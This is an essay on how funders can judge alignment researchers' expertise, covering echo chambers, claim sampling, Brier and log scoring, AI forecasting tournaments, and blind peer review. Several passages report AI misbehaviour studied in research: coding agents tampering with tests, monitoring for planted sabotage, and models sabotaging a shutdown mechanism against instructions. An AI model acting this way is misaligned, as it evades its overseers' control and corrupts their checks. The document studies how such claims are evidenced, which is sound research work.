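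Nguyen discusses three problems that such fields might create. One, the credentials problem, comes from Michael Cholbi, who argued that moral advice is useless because novices can't recognise moral experts and experts don't need advice. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are neither novices nor experts. Someone may reason well but slowly, or know that she has a blind spot, and can benefit from the advice of a friend whose judgement she has reason to respect. Alignment funders are usually partial experts of this kind. They can follow an experiment but may not trust themselves to say which experiments matter.

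If you judge people by whether they agree with you, you can never recognise anyone whose judgment is better than yours, because every disagreement will look like their mistake.

Nguyen thinks he can solve both of these problems, but not the public licence problem. A public licence certifies experts in a way that all sides accept, so that the experts can settle a dispute. Sarah McGrath argued that morality has no such licence, and Nguyen extends the argument to every cognitive island. Libertarians and progressives might agree on who counts as an economist and still disagree about which economists to trust most. A fund might likewise have good private reasons for trusting its advisers on which alignment agendas matter, but applicants from a rival camp will have no reason to accept their authority.

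Cognitive islands also make people vulnerable to what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. This can happen when someone relies on advisers to check the same beliefs she used to choose them, and has no other check. If her judgement is mostly sound, she will choose good advisers and improve, but if it is badly wrong, she will choose advisers with the same fault and become more confident when they agree with her.

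Suppose a fund manager has a mistaken view of how future AI systems will behave. She recruits the three reviewers whose essays she finds most insightful, funds the applicants they praise, and invites the most impressive of them to review the following year. She may be honest and hard-working, and sincerely ask for criticism at every stage. Nguyen contrasts this with the echo chambers that partisan media deliberately create by teaching their audience to distrust everyone else.

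A fund manager with faulty judgement can't correct it by trying harder to be fair, because she would re-examine her beliefs with the same judgement. Listening to everyone equally may not help either. Nguyen describes simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which this policy improved people's beliefs only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. Nguyen finds no easy cure for someone who has no independent way to check her judgement, but the fund manager can still correct hers if she finds even a few checks that don't depend on her view of the problem.

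### Someone who keeps changing your mind

Nguyen answers the agreement problem with three cases. In Challenger, an academic adviser, Scott, keeps raising arguments against his student's considered opinions. The student thinks them over and usually decides that Scott's arguments are better than his own original reasons. The two end up agreeing, but Scott keeps supplying the better arguments, so the student has good reason to think Scott is the better judge. In Explainer, Judith shares a friend's moral intuitions but can explain them far better than he can. In Sensitive, Xiu points out details in works of art that her friend had missed but then recognises as important.

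Challenger is the most useful case for evaluators because it begins with disagreement. Suppose Dev points out that Clara's cheating detector never reads one of the files a model could tamper with, and Clara confirms it. If he finds five such faults in her experiments over a year and she finds only one in his, she has reason to think he is better than she is at finding faults in experiments, even though they still disagree about future models. She should write down each objection and her first reaction as soon as she hears it, since a good objection can seem obvious afterwards.

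Explainer provides weaker evidence because people like to hear their own views expressed well. One of Nguyen's examples of an echo chamber is a selfish person who finds that Ayn Rand puts his views with convincing clarity. Challenger can fail too, because the student still uses his own judgement to decide that Scott's arguments are better, and a persuasive thinker could lead him from one mistake to another. Clara's tally of Dev's objections is safer because she could confirm each one in the code.

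### How much of alignment is an island?

Outsiders can trust a field they can't judge if its results support something they can judge. Nguyen's example is particle physics. He can't assess it himself, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. He calls this "indirect calibration", a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher.

Kitcher himself uses the term more narrowly, according to Goldman. A scientist first judges some colleagues by comparing their opinions with his own, then uses their opinions to judge other people. In alignment, this would repeat the problem with Ann and Beth, because Clara would trust Eva for agreeing with her and then trust whomever Eva recommended. Nguyen's version is more helpful because it ends in a result that both camps can observe.

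Much alignment work makes some claims that both camps can check, alongside others that they can't.

| Claim | A check both camps can accept | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem follows from its definitions | Software verifies a formal version of the proof | Whether the definitions describe real AI systems |
| Training reduced cheating from 20% to 5% | Another team reruns the experiment on fresh tasks | Whether the tasks resemble the cases people worry about |
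| A monitoring tool catches sabotage | Engineers test it on sabotage they have planted | Whether it catches sabotage they didn't think of |
| The method would work on much more capable models | None until such models exist | The whole question |

Nguyen says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from garbage. Outsiders can now test a proof with proof-checking software, but someone still has to confirm that the formal definitions match the ones in the paper.

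Indirect calibration works for claims about today's systems. If software companies adopt a team's training method and their coding agents then tamper with fewer tests, that is good evidence that the team understands these agents. But it is not the same kind of evidence for the team's forecasts as a working reactor is for physics. A reactor wouldn't run if the relevant physics were badly wrong, whereas a coding agent can behave well today even if its training method would fail on a much more capable model. So alignment as a whole isn't a cognitive island, but the question of which work will matter for future systems is close to one.

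### Checking a sample of claims in depth

An evaluator can first divide a paper into separate claims and mark those that both camps would check in the same way. In the anti-cheating paper, these might include the number of tasks, the comparison model's training, and its descriptions of earlier research. She leaves unmarked the claim that the method will work on future models. She then checks every marked claim that would invalidate the paper if false, and a random sample of the others.

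A reviewer who checks a sample of a thinker's claims should choose the sample size in advance and use the same size for allies and opponents. Otherwise she is likely to keep looking longer when she dislikes the conclusion, as the students in Edwards and Smith's experiment did. Selecting the claims at random also stops her from going straight to the ones she already doubts.

Each check should be thorough. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Holden Karnofsky describes studying a narrow question, without relying on other people's judgement, until he can keep up with experts on it. His main example, from his work at the charity evaluator GiveWell, is whether insecticide-treated bednets prevent malaria. The usual summary was that rigorous trials had shown they do. Karnofsky read the trials and found that some of the researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people were using the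 nets, which modern charities don't do. The latest randomised trial had finished in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now distribute.

Karnofsky also looked into a claim that malaria had fallen wherever charities handed out nets. In at least one instance, the supposed data were estimates from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria. He still found the case for bednets mostly sound, though he had more doubts about it than before. He says it held up unusually well, and that most investigations of this kind leave him with many more doubts.

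Because this takes so much time, he often investigates one small part of a subject, looks for people who reason well about that part, and trusts them on the rest. He chooses people who are thoughtful and responsive to arguments rather than people who agree with him. He admits that this can fail because he may lack the background to understand the part he has studied, and because some people who understand the whole subject well may never have studied that part. An evaluator who thinks she has found an error should therefore show it to the thinker before counting it against him.

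Small samples also prove less than they seem to. If a share p of the claims in a long document are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten checks without an error are compatible with up to about a quarter of the claims being wrong (p ≈ 0.26). Thirty clean checks lower that limit to about 10%, and it takes 59 to get it below 5%. The limit is only slightly lower for short papers. If a paper makes 40 checkable claims, ten clean checks can't rule out nine errors.

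Comparing two people is just as hard. Suppose the evaluator checks ten of Clara's claims and ten of Dev's, and finds two errors, both Dev's. If Clara and Dev are equally careful, there is a 47% chance that two errors would both belong to the same person. The evaluator would need far larger samples to rank them by carefulness, but a few checks can expose someone very unreliable. If half of a thinker's claims are wrong, ten checks will almost certainly find at least one error.

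An error rate also gives every mistake the same weight, although a wrong page number matters much less than a missing comparison group. The evaluator should judge how serious a mistake is by whether the result still holds after the mistake is corrected, and she can decide that without asking which side the result helps.

### A checklist for claims about misaligned models

Evaluators of language-model experiments can use a more specialised list of checks. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examine research on "anthropomorphic misalignment", meaning dangerous behaviour that researchers describe in human terms, such as deception, scheming or self-preservation. They argue that many of these studies need stronger evidence for their claims, and they distinguish three levels of evidence.

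| Level | What it supports | What researchers need | What it may justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A model does something at a certain rate in a certain setting | A measurable definition and repeated runs | Monitoring and further research |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a safety-relevant effect in realistic use | Tests across users, wordings and settings, usually with people if the effect is on people | Limits on deployment, or regulation |
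| Causal-mechanistic | A particular factor causes the behaviour | Interventions on that factor and tests of other explanations | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

The level of evidence a study needs depends on its claim. A study can identify the cause of a behaviour without showing that the behaviour does any harm. Gupta and colleagues discuss research on models that sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow shutdown. The original researchers studied this as self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. The claim that the models sabotaged the mechanism still stands, but researchers would need causal evidence to show that the models did so to preserve themselves.

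The paper's checklist covers how researchers define the behaviour, build the data, run the experiment and interpret the results. Researchers following it list two to five other explanations in advance and test examples that look like the behaviour but aren't. For a lie detector, these could be sarcastic remarks or lines from a play. Researchers also compare any AI judge's verdicts with human ones and add a short paragraph about what the evidence doesn't establish.

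Gupta and colleagues' experiments show why such details matter. When they rescored the same model outputs with different AI judges and slightly different scoring rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found that 18% of the scenarios in DeceptionBench, a test of deception in AI models, lacked the factual answer needed to tell whether a model was lying, although the test's creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human raters. After they trained a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, the judge counted 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A study that reports a similar rate after training on harmful data may therefore have measured little more than the effect of unusual training.

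The checklist could serve as a limited public licence, because Clara and Dev can agree on whether a study tested role-play as an alternative explanation without agreeing on how dangerous deceptive models are. Koehler's experiments also give some reason to expect reviewers to be less biased on specific questions like this. But reviewers can still apply the checklist more strictly to papers they dislike, and researchers can satisfy many items without learning anything important. Gupta and colleagues warn against treating the checklist as a universal standard.

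Some people object that waiting for strong evidence is reckless when the possible harm is catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions, but they say researchers should not describe it as strong. An evaluator can apply the same distinction by funding a follow-up to a worrying result while giving the original paper a low score for method.

### Opponents' views and admitted errors

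Reviewers can also check whether a thinker describes other people's views accurately. When one person criticises another for saying something, Karnofsky sometimes finds the original passage and reads it in context. He can judge whether the critic has represented the other person fairly without knowing who is right about the subject. He found misrepresentation so often that he stopped trusting such claims about what others said by default, even when they include a quotation.

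An evaluator can make the test harder by asking Dev to write a page explaining why Clara thinks experiments on current models are informative. The evaluator then asks Clara and her allies whether they would accept it as a statement of their view. It is worth discussing the page with Dev afterwards, because a language model could have written it for him. If Dev fails, the evaluator should discount his criticisms of Clara's approach, but his own experiments may still be excellent. Passing is limited evidence too, since someone can describe an argument perfectly and reject it for a bad reason. Clara and her allies might also unfairly reject any version that doesn't sound persuasive to them.

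Public admissions of error are useful because they show how a thinker handles evidence against himself. Admitting that his main method failed is stronger evidence of this than correcting a typing error, especially if he then changed what he was working on. Counting admissions would favour people who make more mistakes, so a better measure is how many of the errors documented by other people he has acknowledged. If critics showed six definite mistakes in his work and he corrected five, that is a good sign. However, a young researcher with few publications may have had nothing to correct, and once funders reward admissions, applicants will have a reason to confess to harmless mistakes.

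### When careful work doesn't show good judgement

A thinker may pass all these checks and still be wrong about which problems matter. He may write valid proofs, run clean experiments, describe his opponents fairly and correct his mistakes, yet spend ten years on a problem irrelevant to the safety of future systems.

How much a pass should raise the evaluator's trust in a thinker's wider judgement depends on how strongly that judgement is linked to the ability tested. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that he is a good judge of which problems matter. If 80% of good judges and 60% of poor ones would pass, a pass raises her credence only to 0.57, while a failure lowers it to 0.33. If 80% of good judges but only 20% of poor ones would pass, a pass raises it to 0.80. Nobody seems to have measured these rates among alignment researchers, and an evaluator who assumes a strong link will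 overrate careful people if the link is weak.

In one of Nguyen's cases, a man knows that he is insensitive about race, so he consults his friend Jed, whose moral judgement he has found reliable on other subjects. This is reasonable if people who judge well about one part of morality usually judge well about others. In alignment research, the ability to experiment carefully could be much less closely related to the ability to judge which experiments will matter in ten years.

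The evaluator should keep two ratings for each thinker. If Dev passes her checks, she can rely on his reports of his own results and take his objections to other people's experiments seriously. Her trust in his view that we can learn little about future models from current ones should rise much less. The problems he chose years ago, and whether work on them proved useful, would be better evidence of that kind of judgement.

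## Keeping and scoring track records

The problems Dev chose years ago are evidence about his judgement only if events have since shown which problems were worth choosing. He must also have been able to learn from those events, or a good run may have been luck. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although they came from opposite traditions, one stressing the errors of intuition and the other studying how skilled professionals decide. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a good chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting are fairly regular, but individual share prices and political events far in the future are nearly unpredictable. Luck can still matter a lot in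 a regular environment such as poker, where the best move often loses the hand.

Someone who trains language models every week soon learns which techniques reduce cheating on a given set of tasks, but gets no feedback on whether those techniques would work on much more capable models. After ten years, she could be very good at predicting experiments on current models and still be no better than a newcomer at predicting how future ones will behave. An evaluator should therefore sort a person's claims by when they can be checked.

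| When the claim resolves | Example | What an evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year or two | Another team's rerun will find cheating below 8% | Score it |
| Late | The method will fail on much more capable models | Score whatever the thinker expects to see in the meantime |
| Never | The agenda would have succeeded with twice the money | Judge the reasons given for it |

If Dev thinks the anti-cheating method will fail on much more capable models, he may also expect it to get weaker with each new generation, and researchers can test that on the next model. But he may instead expect no warning signs before it fails, and then no short-term forecast can test his view.

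Claims about what funding would achieve are particularly hard to score. A fund can ask whether cheating rates will fall if it pays for a certain agenda, then check after paying. But the money may not have caused any fall, because funds tend to back agendas that already look close to success. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses elections to explain the same problem. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the vote, so a correct forecast that the economy will be bad if the opposition wins doesn't show that electing the opposition harms the economy.

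### Writing the questions and scoring the answers

The evaluator writes the questions before anyone knows the answers. Each question needs a deadline, a source that will settle it, and a rule for what happens if that source disappears. Both thinkers should help choose the questions, so that neither can complain that the list favours the other. Each should give probabilities without seeing the other's.

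Writing the resolution rules takes most of the effort. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count because the models had already been released. A forecaster who had expected governments to step in soon was broadly right but got no credit.

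Other questions fail because the thing they measure changes. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, one question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category before the year ended. Researchers can also misreport what they asked. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to reword a 2025 report that had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress. The figure was the average expert's forecast of the share of panellists who would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match.

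Once the questions resolve, the evaluator can use two standard scores. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the thinker gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so it is never above 0, and higher is better. Under both rules, people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. If a thinker believes q and reports p, her expected Brier score is

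q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p = q. Scoring by plain distance from the truth would reward exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.7 would expect an error of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit, and a single false claim given a probability of 1 ruins the whole record.

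Suppose Clara and Dev answer five questions about the anti-cheating method.

| Question | Clara | Dev | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rerun on fresh tasks finds cheating below 8% | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| The method at least halves cheating on another company's model | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| The improvement survives further training on harder tasks | 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| Auditors find a kind of cheating that the detector misses | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
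| A major AI company reports using the method | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.278 | 0.180 | |
| Average logarithmic score | −0.73 | −0.54 | |

Dev does better on both scores. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would have got 0.25 and −0.69, so Clara did slightly worse than a person who knew nothing. To get the likelihood ratio, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that each of them gave to what happened:

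Clara: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.026

Dev: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.067

The outcomes were about 2.6 times as likely on Dev's probabilities as on Clara's. A funder who started with equal credence in each set of probabilities should now have a credence of about 0.72 in Dev's. The difference between their total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the 2.6 ratio, so logarithmic scoring always ranks two people in the same order as Bayes' rule would, starting from equal credence.

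The lead is fragile. If the improvement had lasted through further training, the ratio would have been 2.1 to 1 in Clara's favour. The multiplication is also valid only if the five questions are independent, but a single blind spot in the detector could have determined the answers to both the third and the fourth.

Answering 0.5 to every question is also too low a standard. Better baselines are how often similar methods have worked before, a continuation of the current trend, or a forecast that nothing will change. AI forecasters now provide a stronger one. Alexander reports that the best of them equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). An evaluator can put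 her five questions to such a system cheaply. If Dev can't beat it, his forecasts have told her little she couldn't have got elsewhere.

### How little a short record proves

Suppose that in the long run one thinker is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and another about 60%. That is a large difference in judgement. If they answer separate, independent sets of questions, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each of them has to answer

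n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance, respectively. A researcher who made ten scorable forecasts a year would need 35 years to make enough of them.

Asking both thinkers the same questions reduces the number, because hard questions are then hard for both of them and only the questions that exactly one gets right can separate them. If those make up a share d of the total, the requirement becomes

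n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.1²) ÷ 0.1²

When d is 0.2, about 150 shared questions are enough. Using shared questions also prevents a thinker from building a good record by choosing easy ones.

Counting correct forecasts wastes information, since it treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. If forecasters give probabilities, an evaluator can choose questions on which two of them disagree sharply. If one always says 70% where the other says 30%, and one of them has the probabilities exactly right, nine questions will on average produce a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1 in that forecaster's favour. If they say 60% and 50%, reaching the same ratio takes about 150 questions. A few questions chosen for disagreement can therefore be more informative than many general ones, though they test only who forecasts better on that subject, not overall.

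### What forecasts about AI have shown

The largest test of forecasts about catastrophic risk began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on the risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The organisers offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

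By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, compares the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
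| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. One surprise of this size supports a ratio of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

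The experts did worse on climate technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts may simply have been more willing to predict change of any sort, which helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, although taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

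The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe. This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions, because 38 questions measure skill poorly and many of them had nothing to do with AI. The people most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so no outcome on those could have made one group much more accurate than the other. To find questions that would better separate the groups, the institute later ran an adversarial collaboration in which 22 forecasters and experts looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk.

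Because many of its questions won't resolve for decades, the tournament also rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. That may be weak evidence about the risks, because people with typical opinions probably find it easier to guess what others think. The format of a question can also affect the answers. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities, but nobody had tested that.

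A separate survey of 421 people's forecasts for 2025 had a similar result. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better on questions about AI benchmarks, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, which allows a check on their calibration. Depending on the question, between 58% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer. The share was lowest for the revenue of three leading AI companies, which reached $30.4 billion a year when the median forecast was $16 billion.

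The institute has since been running a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that a model reached that score soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that 33% meant only five of the fifteen problems.

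In spring 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is that in summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

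People who expected rapid progress deserve credit when an evaluator weighs their next forecast about capabilities. They deserve much less credit on the question that divides Clara and Dev, because none of these results shows whether an alignment method that works on one generation of models will work on a much more capable one.

The panel's estimates of catastrophe can't be scored yet either. In the 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Only the estimate that matches the actual pace of progress can ever be scored.

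### A dispute over one person's record

Most thinkers have never answered a list of questions written in advance, so people reconstruct their track records from old essays. Ben Garfinkel did this for Eliezer Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky was by then saying that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than one from any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

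Garfinkel gave six examples. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001, he expected his small team to build a transhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power making a sudden breakthrough. AI has since advanced with enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated two sets of arguments for AI risk as much stronger than they were, and that he had not publicly acknowledged this mixed record.

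Only the first two are predictions that clearly failed. The forecast from the 2008 debate looks bad but hadn't strictly resolved, and the complaints about weak arguments count against Yudkowsky only if Garfinkel's view of those arguments is right. A reader who agrees with Yudkowsky will reject those complaints, so they are not independent grounds for trusting him less. Most of the old claims also came without probabilities ("My own guess would be no later than 2010" could mean 55% or 95%), so nobody can give them a Brier score.

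Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would give a better impression. How much this weakens his case depends on how many predictions there were to pick from. A thinker who got 90 of 100 predictions right still has ten failures, so a critic can list six of them as easily as for someone who got only half right. Garfinkel later explained that he had chosen the examples that immediately came to mind after reading old essays and mailing lists. He said he should have explained this at the start, and should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or dropped it. But he stood by the claim that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He didn't think one could find a comparable mistake in just anyone's past, because few people in their early twenties decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and found an organisation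 to deal with it.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, replied that a mixed record comes with doing original work. In his view, most people without such failures had never made a big claim. He also pointed out that scoring public statements favours people who report their beliefs after deferring to others over people who report their own impressions. He thought that pioneers are mainly valuable on research questions for showing which ideas to take seriously, and that one can correct for their overconfidence separately. Garfinkel answered that being unusually original does not mean having unusually reliable probabilities, and that the first person to take an idea seriously may also be too attached to it.

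Ngo supported his position with a calculation. He imagined a grant that is worthwhile only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, which Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and Ngo 10%. If Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and gives it 30% of the weight, he gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.2. This makes the grant look twice as good as his own figure did, and he considered that a small change in a field this uncertain. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that people decide by comparing several options, and the differences can then be huge. For example, if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity in only one case out of 10,000. Ngo preferred to judge people by how well the policies they recommended would have worked. Shah agreed that this would be a better measure if anyone could apply it, but he thought applying it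 would be extremely hard, and that stated beliefs at least provide many more data points.

Both have a point, and an evaluator can treat their questions separately. Yudkowsky's early attention to AI risk counts for a lot when she is deciding whose essays to read or which odd idea deserves a small grant. When she needs a probability, his early forecasts are a reason to move his estimate towards other people's. She can't tell from them how far to move it, because nobody recorded a complete set of his predictions and compared it with anyone else's.

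### Records of research judgement

Forecasts about experiments are closer to what evaluators want to know than forecasts about benchmarks or company revenue, and they usually resolve within a year or two. A fund can show its reviewers the method of each project it is about to support and ask, for example, how likely it is that the effect will be at least half the size the applicants expect, or that another team will be able to reproduce it. A fund with 60 projects and three questions about each would have 180 shared questions by the time the projects finished. That would be roughly enough to tell the 70% reviewer from the 60% one if questions about the same project were independent.

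The fund has to collect results from failed projects too. If it scores only published work, reviewers who always predict success will look like good forecasters. A reviewer who predicts results well may still not know which results matter.

Judging whether past work mattered takes hindsight. LessWrong users hold an annual review in which they nominate, discuss and vote on posts from an earlier year, and several machine-learning conferences give test-of-time awards to papers about ten years old. After ten years, fashions have changed and people have had time to use the work. But awards honour a few successes and omit work that the judges once admired and have since forgotten, so they can't show how often anyone's early enthusiasm was justified. A fund could do better by finding out what became of every proposal it received in one year, including those it rejected, and comparing the results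 with its reviewers' original scores. Many of the rejected projects will never have been carried out, so their scores can't be checked.

The people who judge the work in hindsight may also belong to the same camp as those who chose it. Karma, LessWrong's running total of the votes a user has received, makes this worse. Votes from users with more karma count for more, so writers with popular views gain influence over which posts become popular next. A high score shows that the community valued a post, which may be because it was right or because it expressed well what readers already believed.

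Citation counts have a similar fault. If every researcher in a camp cites its founding paper, the paper from a camp of 90 gets nine times as many citations as the paper from a camp of ten, even if the two are equally good. An evaluator learns more by checking who used a piece of work and what for. When researchers who share Dev's doubts about current models build an experiment on Clara's data, they rely on her work even though they disagree with her about what it means.

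## Hiding authors and results from reviewers

Knowing who wrote a paper lets a reviewer consider the author's track record, but it can also distort her judgement of the work. Many journals and conferences therefore hide authors' names from reviewers. Some journals also hide the results, to reduce bias for or against particular findings.

| What reviewers don't see | Bias this can reduce | What can still sway them |
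|---|---|---|
| The author's name | Favouring famous people, friends and allies | The institution, the writing style and the conclusion |
| The institution | Favouring prestigious universities and companies | Equipment or data that only a few places have |
| The results | Rating a method by what it found | The question and the answer the authors expect |
| The conclusion of an essay | Rating each step of an argument by where it leads | Premises that give the conclusion away |

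Author-blind review, which hides who wrote the work, does little about the agreement effect. If Clara reads an anonymized paper by Dev arguing that anti-cheating training will fail on much more capable models, she still knows she disagrees with it. Hiding Dev's name only stops her from making assumptions about the paper based on who wrote it.

### How much a name matters

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments and resubmitted each to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article, which left nine for full review. The journals rejected eight of these, often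 for "serious methodological flaws".

Peters and Ceci's experiment lacked a control group. They did not resubmit any articles with a prestigious name still attached, so nobody knows how many of those the journals would have rejected. They conceded that they could also have submitted low-status papers under high-status names, according to All About Work's *Is Peer Review Truly Unbiased?*. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If they had rejected papers at random at that rate, they would have rejected at least eight of nine papers 44% of the time.

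That comparison is too harsh, because these papers had already passed review once. *Publishing Without Journals* (Lorig, 2026) cites experiments at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. At a 50% rejection rate, the chance that at least eight of nine papers would be rejected is only 2%. The missing names probably hurt the papers' chances, but noise in the review process could explain several of the rejections.

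For *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Among papers with the same blind scores, the odds of a favourable score from a reviewer who saw names were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it came from a top company. A paper with a 25% chance of a favourable score would go up to about 35% with a famous author and 41% with an author from a top company.

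These figures may be too high. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names favoured top institutions, so some may have picked papers by people whose work they already liked. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper also had a correlation of only 0.38, so the blind scores were a rough measure of quality and may have missed ways in which famous authors' papers were better.

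*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by having everyone review the same paper. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it and showed them one author's name or neither. In the cleanest comparison, the invitation named nobody and any name appeared only on the manuscript. Of the roughly 100 reviewers in each group, 65% recommended rejection when they saw Inoua's name, 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw Smith's. Those who saw Smith's name even rated the figures and tables more highly.

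The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast between authors, so most authors' names probably matter much less. Inoua's disadvantage also shrank when the invitation named him, because the people who then agreed to review were more lenient. His disadvantage compared with anonymous review was then no longer statistically significant, although Smith's advantage was significant.

Other trials have had mixed results. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) varied the country and university on abstracts shown to 4,147 scientists, and found only weak evidence of bias. But *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022) describes a large randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* in which authors from richer or more English-speaking countries did much better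 than others only when reviewers knew who they were. In PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*, Hilda Bastian points out that the trial's three researchers edited the journal themselves, and that she could find no analysis plan written in advance. She lists ten randomised trials, most of them at medical journals, and says most showed no effect.

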